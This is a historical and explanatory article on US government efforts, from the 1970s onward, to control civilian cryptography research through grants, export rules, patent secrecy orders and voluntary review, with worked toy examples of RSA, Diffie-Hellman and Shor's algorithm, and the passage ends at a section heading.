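# Government review and secrecy in cryptography and code-breaking research

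## Ciphers, code-breaking research and the means of controlling it

Cryptography is the design of codes that keep information secret or prove who sent it. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break codes, or how much work that would take. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, dominated both fields in the United States. A small commercial market existed, but the government classified the most advanced techniques, as the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) recounts.

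Once universities and companies began to publish cryptography research, US officials looked for ways to read civilian results early, delay them or keep them out of print. They have used research funding, export law, patent law and plain requests. The most recent attempt concerns AI companies. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, and that the Trump administration had asked the labs to pause that work.

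### Keys, signatures and hard problems

Encryption uses a key to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. In older systems, the sender and receiver share one secret key, which someone has to carry from one to the other beforehand. Public-key cryptography removes this need by giving each user a public key, which anyone may know, and a matching secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can unscramble it.

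Rivest, Shamir and Adleman (1977), in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, described such a system, now called RSA after their initials. They pointed out that it also works in reverse, so the owner can apply the secret key to a message and anyone can check the result with the public key. Phones use this method, called a digital signature, to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer.

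RSA is simple enough to work through with a pocket calculator. ThatsMaths' *A Toy Example of RSA Encryption* (2016) builds a key from the primes 5 and 11:

1. Multiply the primes to get 55. This number is public.
2. Subtract one from each prime and multiply again: 4 × 10 = 40. This number stays secret.
3. Pick a public exponent that shares no factor with 40, here 7.
4. Find the secret exponent, which is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 7 and divided by 40. It is 23, because 7 × 23 = 161 = 4 × 40 + 1.

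To send the number 8, the sender computes 8⁷ = 2,097,152, divides by 55 and transmits the remainder, 2. The receiver computes 2²³ = 8,388,608, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 8. To sign the number 8, the owner of the key raises it to the power 23, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 17. Anyone can then check the signature by raising 17 to the power 7 and dividing by 55, which leaves 8.

An eavesdropper knows 55 and 7 and has intercepted the 2. If she can factor 55 into 5 × 11, she can calculate 40 and then 23, as the owner did. She can then read every message to the owner and forge the owner's signature. Factoring 55 takes a moment, but real RSA keys commonly use a 2,048-bit number, which has more than 600 decimal digits. No published method factors a well-chosen number of that size on ordinary computers in any useful time.

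Elliptic-curve systems rest on a different problem. The public part is a curve, a starting point on it and a rule for "adding" two points to get a third. A user picks a secret number *k*, adds the starting point to itself *k* times and publishes the resulting point. Shortcuts such as repeated doubling make this calculation quick. Working back from the two points to *k*, known as the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem, is very slow on ordinary computers. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google researchers, notes that elliptic-curve keys are almost ten times smaller than RSA keys of similar strength. Elliptic-curve keys protect web traffic, private messaging, electronic passports and many cryptocurrencies.

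Lattice systems use a regular grid of points, and the task is to find the grid point nearest to a given point off the grid. On a sheet of paper, this is easy to do by eye. In hundreds of dimensions, with an awkward description of the grid, it becomes extremely hard, and cryptographers believe that well-chosen versions are hard for quantum computers too. According to TechTarget's *An explanation of post-quantum cryptography*, the US standards FIPS 203 for encryption and FIPS 204 for signatures are based on lattice problems.

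Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Confidence that they are hard comes from people trying to solve them and failing. *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the agency's selection of new systems in these terms. Cryptographers around the world attacked the candidates in public for seven years and found weaknesses in some of them. Researchers have studied the problems behind the surviving standards for more than three decades. Published cryptanalysis is therefore useful to defenders even when it fails, and a rule that kept attacks secret would also remove some of the evidence that the remaining systems are sound.

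### What a code-breaking result can be

The simplest result of code-breaking research is a practical break, in which someone recovers a key or reads a message. In March 1991 the company RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers for people to factor, and the smallest, which had 100 digits, was factored within two weeks. Attackers can learn from such a break which keys are vulnerable now, and everyone else can learn how much longer their keys have to be.

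A faster code-breaking algorithm may break nothing when it first appears if the computers needed to run it at full size are too expensive or don't exist. It still changes how long a system can be expected to remain secure.

A lower resource estimate changes even less. A resource estimate is a calculation of how many qubits, operations and hours a quantum attack would need. Researchers can lower one by arranging a known algorithm more cleverly, without a new idea about the underlying problem. This doesn't make anyone's messages readable, but it makes a machine that could read them easier to build.

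### How a quantum computer would break RSA

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would quickly solve both the factoring and elliptic-curve problems on a large quantum computer. It works by finding the length of a repeating cycle. The number 55 can again serve as an example.

List the powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 55: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 9, 18 and so on. The twentieth remainder is 1, and from there the list repeats. Now take the power halfway through the cycle, the tenth, whose remainder is 34. Squaring it has to bring the remainder back to 1, so 34² − 1 is a multiple of 55. But 34² − 1 is 33 × 35. The number 33 shares the factor 11 with 55, and 35 shares the factor 5. The secret primes are out. (Some starting numbers give a useless halfway point, and then one tries another.)

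An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except for finding the length of the cycle, which for a real key can be a number hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a blend of 0 and 1, so a row of qubits can hold a blend of an enormous number of exponents. The machine computes the remainders for the whole blend, but a measurement gives only one outcome, so Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere like waves. Outcomes that do not fit the cycle mostly cancel, outcomes that fit it reinforce each other, and the measurement very probably gives a number from which the length can be calculated. On an elliptic curve, the same method finds a pattern among sums of points, from which *k* can be calculated.

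The resources needed for the attack depend mostly on the number of logical qubits and Toffoli gates it uses. Physical qubits are prone to errors, so engineers spread the information of one reliable qubit, called a logical qubit, over many unreliable physical ones. The number of logical qubits largely determines the size of the machine. The running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are operations on three qubits that flip the last one only if the other two are both 1. Enough of these gates can carry out the arithmetic in Shor's algorithm, but performing them without error takes substantial resources.

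Logical qubits and gates can be traded against each other. For the 256-bit elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses, Babbush and colleagues cite an earlier design with about 1,100 logical qubits and more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Their own design needs either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates, or 1,450 and 70 million. The first option uses about 100 more logical qubits than the earlier design but over 99.9 per cent fewer gates. They assume about 15 microseconds per gate, at which rate 70 million gates would take about 18 minutes and the earlier design would take over 17 days.

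The Google estimate is fewer than half a million physical qubits, or several hundred for each logical qubit, compared with about nine million in an earlier estimate. Part of the difference may come from the hardware, since the earlier estimate was for a machine based on light and Google's is for superconducting circuits. Nobody has built either machine, and both estimates depend on assumptions about error rates (one error in a thousand operations, in Google's case) and about how the qubits connect.

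Existing quantum computers are much too small and unstable for such an attack, according to NIST. But an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable machine exists, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". Landau (2014), in *Under the Radar*, a history of the NSA's dealings with private telecommunications, gives health records as an example of data that may need protection for 25 years. A health record intercepted in 2026 would then be at risk from any suitable machine built before 2051, even if the hospital changed its encryption in 2027. Signatures are less exposed to this risk, because a forger generally needs the machine while people still trust the old key.

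The remedy is post-quantum cryptography (PQC), public-key systems designed to resist quantum computers. NIST completed the principal PQC standards in 2024. Vulnerable cryptography in deployed systems still has to be replaced, and NIST expects this migration to be harder than any earlier one of its kind. The length of the migration matters for every argument about secrecy, because keeping an attack secret helps only if people use the time to replace the cryptography it breaks.

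### The NSA's two duties

The NSA reads foreign communications, which is called signals intelligence, and protects American ones. Its website lists both missions. The eavesdropping is much better known. Landau counts fifty pages on it in David Kahn's classic history, *The Codebreakers*, and ten on the NSA's protective work.

A single publication can bring the NSA's two duties into conflict. If a mathematician publishes a strong new cipher, American banks can use it to protect themselves, but foreign ministries can adopt it too, and the NSA may lose messages it used to read. If she publishes an attack on a widely used cipher, the effect depends on whether the NSA already knew of it. If the attack is new to the agency, it can use the attack against foreign users who are slow to change ciphers, and foreign services can do the same against Americans who are slow to change. If the NSA was already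 using the attack secretly, publication alerts its targets and the agency loses a source, but the Americans who had been exposed all along are also alerted.

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director, said in 1979 that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" threatened to do serious damage to both duties, in a statement that MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reproduces on a lecture slide. His warning fairly describes some cases, but it leaves out those in which an open paper lets the owners of a weak system learn of the weakness and repair it.

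The conflict has become sharper as soldiers and civilians have come to use the same equipment. The President's Review Group, a panel that reported in 2013 after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance, explained that a military commander can order a repair in secret, but telling the owners of millions of civilian systems what to fix usually tells adversaries too. The panel also worried that people in the agency who had found a way into a system might not want anyone to close it, and that senior managers notice a successful interception more than routine defence. It recommended moving the agency's protective branch into a separate agency, though it accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other and would have to keep working together.

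The NSA has not consistently favored either of its two duties, securing communications and eavesdropping on them. According to Landau, it worked against securing private communications from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, then began helping companies secure them, knowing that its own targets would benefit. In the 2000s it helped companies while also promoting an algorithm that its own eavesdroppers could defeat. An outsider who gives the NSA a research result therefore cannot easily tell which duty will guide its response.

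### Means of control

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out independently of the government. The National Research Council describes how a court used these rules to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, and how the injunction ended after a newspaper published similar information. Cryptography has narrower rules, including an old ban on publishing information about diplomatic codes. No general law makes a civilian's discovery in cryptography automatically secret, so officials have had to rely on the means described below.

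| Means | Whom it reaches | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of the state's own work | Government staff and contractors | Yes, but it does not stop an outsider from finding the same thing |
| Grant conditions | Researchers who accept the money | Yes, as a term of the grant; a researcher can refuse the money |
| Export licences | People who send listed products or technical data abroad, or share such data with foreign nationals at home | Yes, by law, with an exemption for most open research |
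| Secrecy orders | Inventors who apply for a patent | Yes, by law |
| Voluntary review before publication | Authors who choose to submit a paper | No |
| Informal requests | Anyone officials decide to approach | No; VandeHei found it unclear whether every AI lab had paused when asked |

The government's binding controls mostly do not apply to researchers who work without government money, seek no patents and publish openly, and they apply even less to researchers in other countries. The government can do little except try to persuade these people, although a request can carry more weight when it comes from officials who also award contracts and export licences.

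## Research grants, export warnings and secrecy orders, 1975 to 1987

### Who may pay for cryptography research

The NSA's early disputes with civilian cryptographers were partly about money. In June 1975 a researcher with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university science, told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund research in cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants in the field and asked the foundation's lawyers whether this was true. Six days later they replied that they could find no such law and that the NSA's own legal office knew of none. The correspondence appears in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations on its inquiry into official control of privately produced research.

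On 20 April 1977 two NSA officials, Cecil Corry and David Boak, visited Weingarten and raised the question again. According to his note of the meeting, they suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency "control" over all cryptographic work. He answered that the foundation's lawyers had found no directive covering research. The officials dropped the subject, but later remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

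Weingarten agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for review, but said he would not accept secret reviews, in which the agency advised against a grant without being able to tell him why. Three weeks later Corry thanked the foundation for its willingness to consider the "security implications" of grant applications. John Pasta, who ran the NSF division concerned, told his superiors that he had not agreed to this and did not feel qualified to do it. In November he set out the terms in writing. The foundation would send proposals that dealt explicitly with cryptology to the NSA. It would treat any technical comments as an ordinary review and keep them on file, and applicants could ask for a copy without the reviewer's name.

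These terms gave the NSA less influence than they may appear to. The NSF had said that it would not act on an objection without reasons, and an agency that breaks codes often cannot explain an objection without revealing what it can do. Boak described this difficulty in a series of classified lectures for new staff, *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981). People kept asking whether the NSA could break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the government had published in 1977 for unclassified data. Boak would not answer, because a "no" would show other countries the upper limit of the agency's abilities and a "yes" would show them a minimum. The same reasoning would apply to many objections to a research proposal.

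Proposals were also a poor guide to results. According to the NSA's internal history of the period, the agency had reviewed the application for the grant that helped pay for RSA. Ronald Rivest had worded it so generally that the reviewers saw no threat and returned it without comment. They were all the more unhappy with the outcome because government cryptographers in Britain had already found the method and were keeping it secret. Closer reading would probably not have helped much, because applicants in basic research don't yet know the answers to the questions they propose to study.

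The Office of Naval Research had funded part of the RSA work, so Admiral Inman, the NSA's new director, visited the head of the office, who promised to coordinate future grants with the NSA. Outsiders cannot easily tell what effect this had, because funding agencies often do not have to explain why they reject an application (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014, *Keeping Secrets*).

The Senate's intelligence committee investigated complaints that the NSA had pressured the NSF, and reported in April 1978 that it had not. But the committee thought the vagueness of the rules was bad for scholarship. One of its recommendations was that the two agencies discuss a role for the NSA in reviewing proposals, although the NSA already had one.

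### The Adleman grant

In September 1978 the NSF's director, Richard Atkinson, suggested to Inman that the NSA start a programme of unclassified university grants, worth perhaps $2 million to $3 million. The foundation could then spend less on the subjects that worried the agency. Inman found the idea "most attractive".

An attempt by the NSF and the NSA to have the NSA fund some of Leonard Adleman's research went badly. On 14 August 1980 an NSF official telephoned Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cryptosystem, to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. When Adleman asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter". The next day the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, telephoned and explained that the NSA wanted to pay for the work instead.

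Adleman did not want the NSA's money. He had applied to a foundation that supported open science, and he asked what would happen if the NSA classified his results and he refused to comply. He thought he could lose the grant and have nobody to appeal to. Adleman studied what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science. His colleague Rivest was also worried, because he thought officials were stretching the word "cryptography" to cover this work.

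Inman told the journal *Science* that the NSA simply wanted to fund the research itself, and that Adleman's proposal had looked like a good place to start. Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a study for the National Academies, that Inman had written to the NSF in July and August about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that open publication of the probable results would seriously harm national security. The two explanations are compatible, but the letters make Adleman's fear of classification look reasonable.

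The NSF approved Adleman's grant on 9 December 1980, on the new condition that he tell it at once about any result that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. If they classified the result, he had to help them secure his notes. MIT, Rivest's university, objected to this wording because it conflicted with MIT's policy on cryptographic research. The university also thought it unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest received his grant in September 1981 on terms that MIT and the NSF had negotiated.

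The NSA had obtained a possible two-month delay in publication, but only if the researcher recognised that a result was sensitive and reported it. The first judgment was therefore made by the researcher, who had the most to gain from publishing. An executive order of April 1982 confirmed this arrangement for grants generally. The NSA started its own programme of unclassified grants and made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year.

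Boak had expected the government to have more influence, because it funded nearly all serious unclassified cryptography research in universities. He thought this "wedge" was less effective because most of the officials who awarded the funding had come from universities and believed in open research. Weingarten's conduct in 1977 fits that description well. He also wrote in his note that any dealings with the NSA should be formal, and that much more senior officials should debate whether an intelligence agency should take charge of protecting civilian data.

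### The Stanford papers

While the NSF and the NSA were arguing about grants, a group at Stanford University was already publishing. In November 1976, Martin Hellman and his student Whitfield Diffie described public-key cryptography in *New Directions in Cryptography*. The paper appeared in a journal of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society. RSA, which followed in 1977, solved a problem they had posed.

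Their paper also contained a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens to everything they send. Small numbers are enough to show how it works:

1. Alice and Bob openly agree on the prime 23 and the starting number 5.
2. Alice picks a secret number, 3. She computes 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10.
3. Bob picks a secret number, 7. He computes 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 17.
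4. Alice raises Bob's 17 to the power 3, divides by 23 and gets the remainder 14. Bob raises Alice's 10 to the power 7, divides by 23 and also gets 14.

Both have worked out the remainder when 5 to the power 21 is divided by 23, by different routes, so they now share the key 14. The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 17. To get the key, she would have to find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10 or 17 when divided by 23. This is easy with a prime as small as 23, but extremely slow on an ordinary computer when the prime has hundreds of digits.

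This ended the need to carry keys by courier, which large governments could manage more easily than most companies. Hellman later recalled that civilian researchers were ecstatic about the paper and that the NSA was "apoplectic". According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material, but it still regarded the technique as classified. Hellman had tried to avoid such a conflict by asking NSA staff which areas of research he should keep away from, but they would not tell him.

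DES had already caused bad feeling. Hellman and Diffie had campaigned against the cipher because they thought its key was too short. The NSA's history confirms that the agency had tried to persuade IBM, which designed the cipher, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. An attacker who tries every key has 256 times as many to try with 64 bits as with 56. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it.

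### Joseph Meyer's letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the IEEE, wrote to the society, giving only his home address. He had noticed that it was publishing technical articles on encryption and would soon hold a symposium on information theory at Cornell University that included several papers on the subject. He warned that cryptography fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for weapons, and that the authors and the IEEE might face prosecution. He wrote that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect." He named no authors, but the journal issues he listed contained Hellman's articles.

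The argument that sharing cryptographic research could require an export licence had some basis in the regulations. Anyone who wanted to export an item on a list of munitions needed a licence from the State Department, and the list included cryptographic devices and the unpublished technical data needed to make them. If "export" covered any way of passing such data to a foreigner, posting a journal to a subscriber in Paris might require a licence, and so might giving a lecture with a foreign visitor in the audience. However, the rules exempted information that was already public, and nobody had tested in court whether the government could use them to stop a scientist from making new information public.

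Reporters at *Science* found out that Meyer worked for the NSA, and many people assumed that the agency had prompted him to write the letter. The Senate's intelligence committee concluded that he had acted alone. The agency's internal history says the same, but adds that he had been promoting the idea behind the letter inside the NSA, which was considering it among several ways to stop publication. The letter itself was therefore probably unauthorised. Inman recalled ruefully that Meyer had sent it almost exactly when Inman took over as director.

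Hellman took the letter to John Schwartz, a lawyer for Stanford. In a memo, Hellman conceded that secrecy about ciphers had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that businesses now needed cryptography, as they had not in the 1940s, because computers were handling more and more private and commercial information. He added that poor civilian ciphers had themselves become a threat to national security.

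Schwartz reviewed the laws that might apply. Neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to prevent the publication of unclassified research. The remaining law was the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which authorized the regulations Meyer had cited. Read broadly, it might treat a public talk about a cipher as an arms export, but Schwartz doubted that a prosecution would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The Justice Department reached a similar view of the regulations in a private opinion the following May. Schwartz concluded that the group could lawfully publish. Hellman recalled that Schwartz also told him Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost.

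The symposium opened three days after Schwartz gave his opinion. Two of Hellman's doctoral students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, would normally have presented their own papers, but Schwartz advised against it. They were not employees, so Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills, and a long trial would do more damage to someone starting a career than to a tenured professor. Hellman left the decision to them. Both wanted to speak at first, but after talking to their families they agreed to let Hellman present for them. He did so on 10 October 1977, with Merkle and Pohlig standing beside him on the stage.

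The government took no action. The letter failed to suppress the research, since everyone at the symposium heard the results and press coverage brought them to many more people. It did keep two students from presenting their own work, because they had the most to lose if its vague threat of prosecution was real.

### What the NSA was afraid of

In his lectures, Boak's main worry about open research was that first-class American mathematicians who studied code-breaking deeply would teach foreign governments to protect their messages better. He thought it less likely, but possible, that they would publish an attack that endangered American ciphers.

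Wallerstein adds that cipher machines stay in service for decades. In 1982 some of the government's equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing systems to last until 2030. The agency feared that published theory would make its older machines obsolete sooner, because it could not replace them all quickly.

Neither fear was foolish, but the agency was much worse at telling which research deserved it. Others in the agency had considered public-key cryptography too dangerous to publish, yet in 1981, four years after RSA appeared, Boak told his audience that the NSA was not ready to accept it "as a wave of the future". He said that the keys were about 1,000 bits long, the calculations were heavy, and a stranger could pretend to be anyone. These were real problems, and engineers later dealt with them well enough to put the method into nearly every web browser.

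Inman was puzzled about why professors cared about encryption, because he thought its customers were governments and drug dealers. He travelled to California to ask, and academics there explained that companies would soon have to protect their computers and could not expect the government to do it.

A panel of senior NSA staff told Inman he could do nothing, ask for a new law, or seek voluntary cooperation from companies and universities. Those who favoured doing nothing argued, reasonably, that a public quarrel about ciphers would make foreign governments think about their own, and that some would buy better ones. Inman decided to try for a law, and his lawyers drafted a bill for a US Cryptologic Board with the power to restrict sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years. Anyone who disobeyed could face five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. In effect, the NSA wanted some of the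 control over cryptography that the Atomic Energy Act gave the government over nuclear research.

The NSA's history describes the bill as "basically dead on arrival". The Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over matters that affected individual rights and academic freedom, and was moving some responsibility for civilian cryptography to the Commerce Department. Boak thought the bill also failed because the public could picture what an atomic bomb would do but had no comparable sense of danger about codes. Hellman doubted that the bill would have worked even if it had passed, since researchers would give a hundred talks about a result before they submitted it to a journal.

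Decades later, Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he expected, so the harm was smaller than he had feared. In hindsight, he would have asked how quickly the new systems could protect companies as well as the government. He gave the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak civilian security can do. Hellman still believed he had been right about the need for cryptography, but he was troubled by how he had made the decision to fight. He said that at the height of the dispute he had stopped asking what was right and thought instead about the impact he could have. He later learned from a documentary about the building of the atomic bomb how dangerous that way of deciding could be.

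Inman's recollection is useful evidence because he had every reason to remember the damage, but it doesn't settle whether the NSA was wrong to worry in 1977. Foreign governments might have moved faster than they did, and he describes only the years he knew about.

### How a secrecy order works

The government had one power that was already law. Congress first allowed the Patent Office to keep inventions secret in 1917, for the duration of the war, and renewed the power in 1940 and 1942. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made it permanent. In 1980, when the House committee examined it, the procedure ran as follows:

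1. Patent examiners with security clearances looked at every application, and compared it with lists of sensitive subjects that the defence agencies had supplied.
2. If publication might harm national security, the Patent Office showed the application to the agencies concerned.
3. An agency head could then declare that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order. Its staff could point out that the invention was already in print, but they could not refuse.
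4. The applicant could no longer disclose the invention or seek a patent abroad without permission. The Patent Office carried on examining the application, and if the invention qualified for a patent, it told the applicant so and withheld the patent.
5. The order lasted a year. The agency could renew it every year by stating that the national interest still required secrecy.

If the government had a property interest in an invention, for instance because it had paid for the work, only the agency with that interest could ask for a secrecy order. However, the agency needed to believe only that disclosure "might" be harmful.

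The one-year limit on secrecy orders had little effect for most of the Act's early history. Orders issued during a national emergency stayed in force until six months after it ended, and the emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 lasted until 1978. As a result, nobody had to review an order for 27 years. One patent application filed in 1933 was still secret in 1980, at the NSA's request.

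Anyone who knowingly broke a secrecy order risked two years in prison, a $10,000 fine or both, and could lose the right to a patent. The applicant could appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but only after the officials responsible had refused a request to lift the order. Between 1958 and 1980 only three appeals reached the Commerce Department, and in each case the agency dropped the order before the Secretary ruled. No court had reviewed whether an order was justified, and the government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking one, so the constitutional question remained open.

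An inventor could also claim compensation for damage from the order and for the government's use of the invention. This right began once the Patent Office had found the invention patentable. If the agency offered too little, the inventor could sue. Officials told the committee of 29 claims against the Defense Department since 1945, a period in which the military had asked for tens of thousands of orders. Ten of the claims had ended in refusal. The large settlements went to large companies. International Telephone and Telegraph, for example, received $1 million in 1961, plus further licence fees, for a radar invention.

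The committee called a private inventor's right to compensation "more illusory than real". To claim damages, she had to show what the invention would have earned, but the secrecy order forbade her to describe it to possible customers. Defence officials held that if the government was the only likely buyer and had not bought the invention, she had lost nothing.

### How many orders there are

Most secrecy orders cover patent applications that were already classified when they were filed. In the 1979 fiscal year the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of these orders, 200 covered applications that were already classified, usually because a government laboratory or a defence contractor had written them. The other 43 covered applications with no classification, or about one for every 2,500 applications received.

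The number of secrecy orders in force peaked at 6,149 in the late 1950s and fell to roughly 3,500 by 1980. By the end of the 2020 fiscal year it had risen again to 5,915, according to Federation of American Scientists figures that a reader quotes in the comments on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog. The same reader found that the Patent Office had issued only 45 new orders that year, compared with 121 in 2016. The total was high mainly because agencies kept renewing old orders.

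Cryptography accounts for very little of this total. Inman told the House committee in 1980 that the NSA had just seven orders in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. It had cancelled 62 in one recent year. According to the 2021 comment, the agency made its latest requests, only a couple, in the 2017 fiscal year. The total is therefore useful for understanding military technology, but it is almost no help in judging how far the government controls civilian research on codes. The individual cases are more informative for that purpose.

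### George Davida's cipher device

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a device to protect computers from intruders with the help of an NSF grant. A foundation that handled the university's patents applied for a patent on the device in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 Davida received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. He could not tell from the order why the invention was dangerous, how long he had to keep quiet or how he could appeal.

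He could not see how to obey the secrecy order. He had put some of the material in a research proposal, and the department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked. The order required him to list the people who had seen the work, which meant involving his colleagues. When he first heard about the order, by telephone, several students were in his office and could hear him. He worried that if the material got out, he would have to prove that he had not leaked it.

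The university's chancellor wrote to the NSF's director for help. A Milwaukee newspaper reported the story before the director replied, and the *New York Times* soon followed. The Patent Office cancelled the order in June, less than two months after it arrived. Inman called the order a bureaucratic error. He said the material was already in the open literature, and a middle-level employee had been able to request secrecy without anyone checking. He set up a board of senior staff to approve such requests in future. The committee did not accept the excuse, because the Act made the head of the agency responsible. It also questioned whether the Patent Office should have shown the NSA the application at all, since the NSF had paid for the research and had not asked for secrecy.

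Inman said in his defence that Davida would not have faced a secrecy order if he had published the device in an academic journal. That was true, and it meant that the government could silence a researcher who described an idea to the Patent Office but not one who published it.

### Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler

In October 1977, Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle applied for a patent on a cheap scrambler for telephone and radio conversations. They received a secrecy order at about the same time as Davida. Inman had decided on theirs himself, whereas Davida's was a clerical accident.

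Inman's staff had disagreed about whether the scrambler should be secret. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* quotes at length from an internal NSA article about the dispute. The scrambler used spread spectrum, which spreads a signal over a wide band of radio frequencies so that it is harder to pick out. The agency's research branch and the branch that protected American communications saw no reason for secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that Nicolai had made clever use of well-known techniques, and that so many similar systems were public that it was too late to keep the technology secret. The eavesdropping branch considered the device dangerous. Inman chose to "err on the side of national security".

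This cautious approach in effect lets one worried department outvote two others, and the inventor suffers if that department is wrong. Nicolai fought the order, accusing the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted it on 11 October 1978. He and his partners received their patent in February 1980. By then the order had brought them a lot of publicity. Inman observed, with some irritation, that their public relations people were telling customers that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be worth having.

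In 1981 Boak gave "past insistence on patent secrecy for trivial devices" as an example of officials claiming irreparable harm where there is little or none. He did not name the devices.

### The Fiat, Shamir and Feige identification scheme

The third case involved Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA), who worked outside the United States, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. They had devised a way for a person or a smart card to prove its identity without giving away the secret used to prove it. The method is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.

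The number 55 can serve for a simple version. Alice publishes 55 and 34. Her secret is 12, because 12² = 144 leaves the remainder 34 when divided by 55. To prove that she knows it, she picks a random number, say 9, squares it and sends the remainder, 26. The checker now tosses a coin to choose one of two questions:

- "What was your random number?" Alice sends 9, and the checker confirms that 9² leaves 26.
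- "What is your random number times your secret?" Alice computes 9 × 12 = 108 and sends the remainder, 53. The checker confirms that 53² and 26 × 34 both leave 4.

An impostor who doesn't know the secret, 12, can prepare an answer to either question but not to both, so she has an even chance of failing each round. After 20 rounds, with a new random number in each, her chance of getting through is less than one in a million. In each round, the checker sees only a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number, and he learns nothing new about the secret from either. With a large enough number in place of 55, working out the secret from the published values is as hard as factoring that number.

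The three applied for an American patent and presented the scheme at conferences in 1986, some abroad. In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered them to keep it secret. They were not Americans, had done the work in Israel, and had already described it to researchers in several countries. Cryptographers protested, and the government soon withdrew the order.

Secrecy orders were weak partly because they came late. Once an application had been on file for six months without an order, the law let the inventor file abroad as well, so the agencies treated six months as the time they had for review. The orders on Davida and the Israelis both arrived at about that point. Six months may be quick enough for a defence contractor whose staff already keep their work secret, but academics give talks and send drafts to colleagues as soon as they have a result, and a good result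 can reach everybody in the field in that time.

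## Voluntary review of papers before publication, 1979 to 1989

### Inman's public case for limits

After the failure of Inman's bill, the NSA set up a voluntary system in which it read cryptography papers before publication, according to Corrigan-Gibbs.

Inman first had to persuade people that there was a problem. In March 1979 he put his case to an association of military communications specialists and called for a dialogue with universities. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes the damage he had in mind. Like Boak, Inman feared that a paper might prompt a foreign government to replace a weak cipher, or expose a fault in an American one. He also feared that rapid growth in private research would end the agency's dominance of the field.

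Pierce, a legal writer, took these fears seriously because code-breaking had achieved so much. It had given the US Pacific Fleet a great advantage at Midway in 1942. During arms talks in 1972, the NSA read the Soviets' confidential negotiating positions, which helped American diplomats secure the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Pierce also explained that the agency wanted to see papers before publication because the criminal law on classified information applied only after disclosure, when the harm was done, and a trial might reveal more than the paper had.

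In his NSA lectures, Boak complained that the exchange was one-sided. The agency spent tens of millions of dollars trying to find out how the Soviet Union protected its messages, and it had yet to see a single unclassified Soviet document on cryptography, while Americans published comparable information for anyone to read. The complaint is fair for details of government equipment but applies less well to university research. The Soviet Union would learn nothing about American military ciphers from a professor's new cipher unless the two shared a design.

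Boak thought the outcome would depend more on the good will of influential academics than on laws or money. He had noticed that the governing bodies of some universities were more willing than many of their professors to accept a duty to national security. He said Inman aimed much of his quiet work at such officials.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

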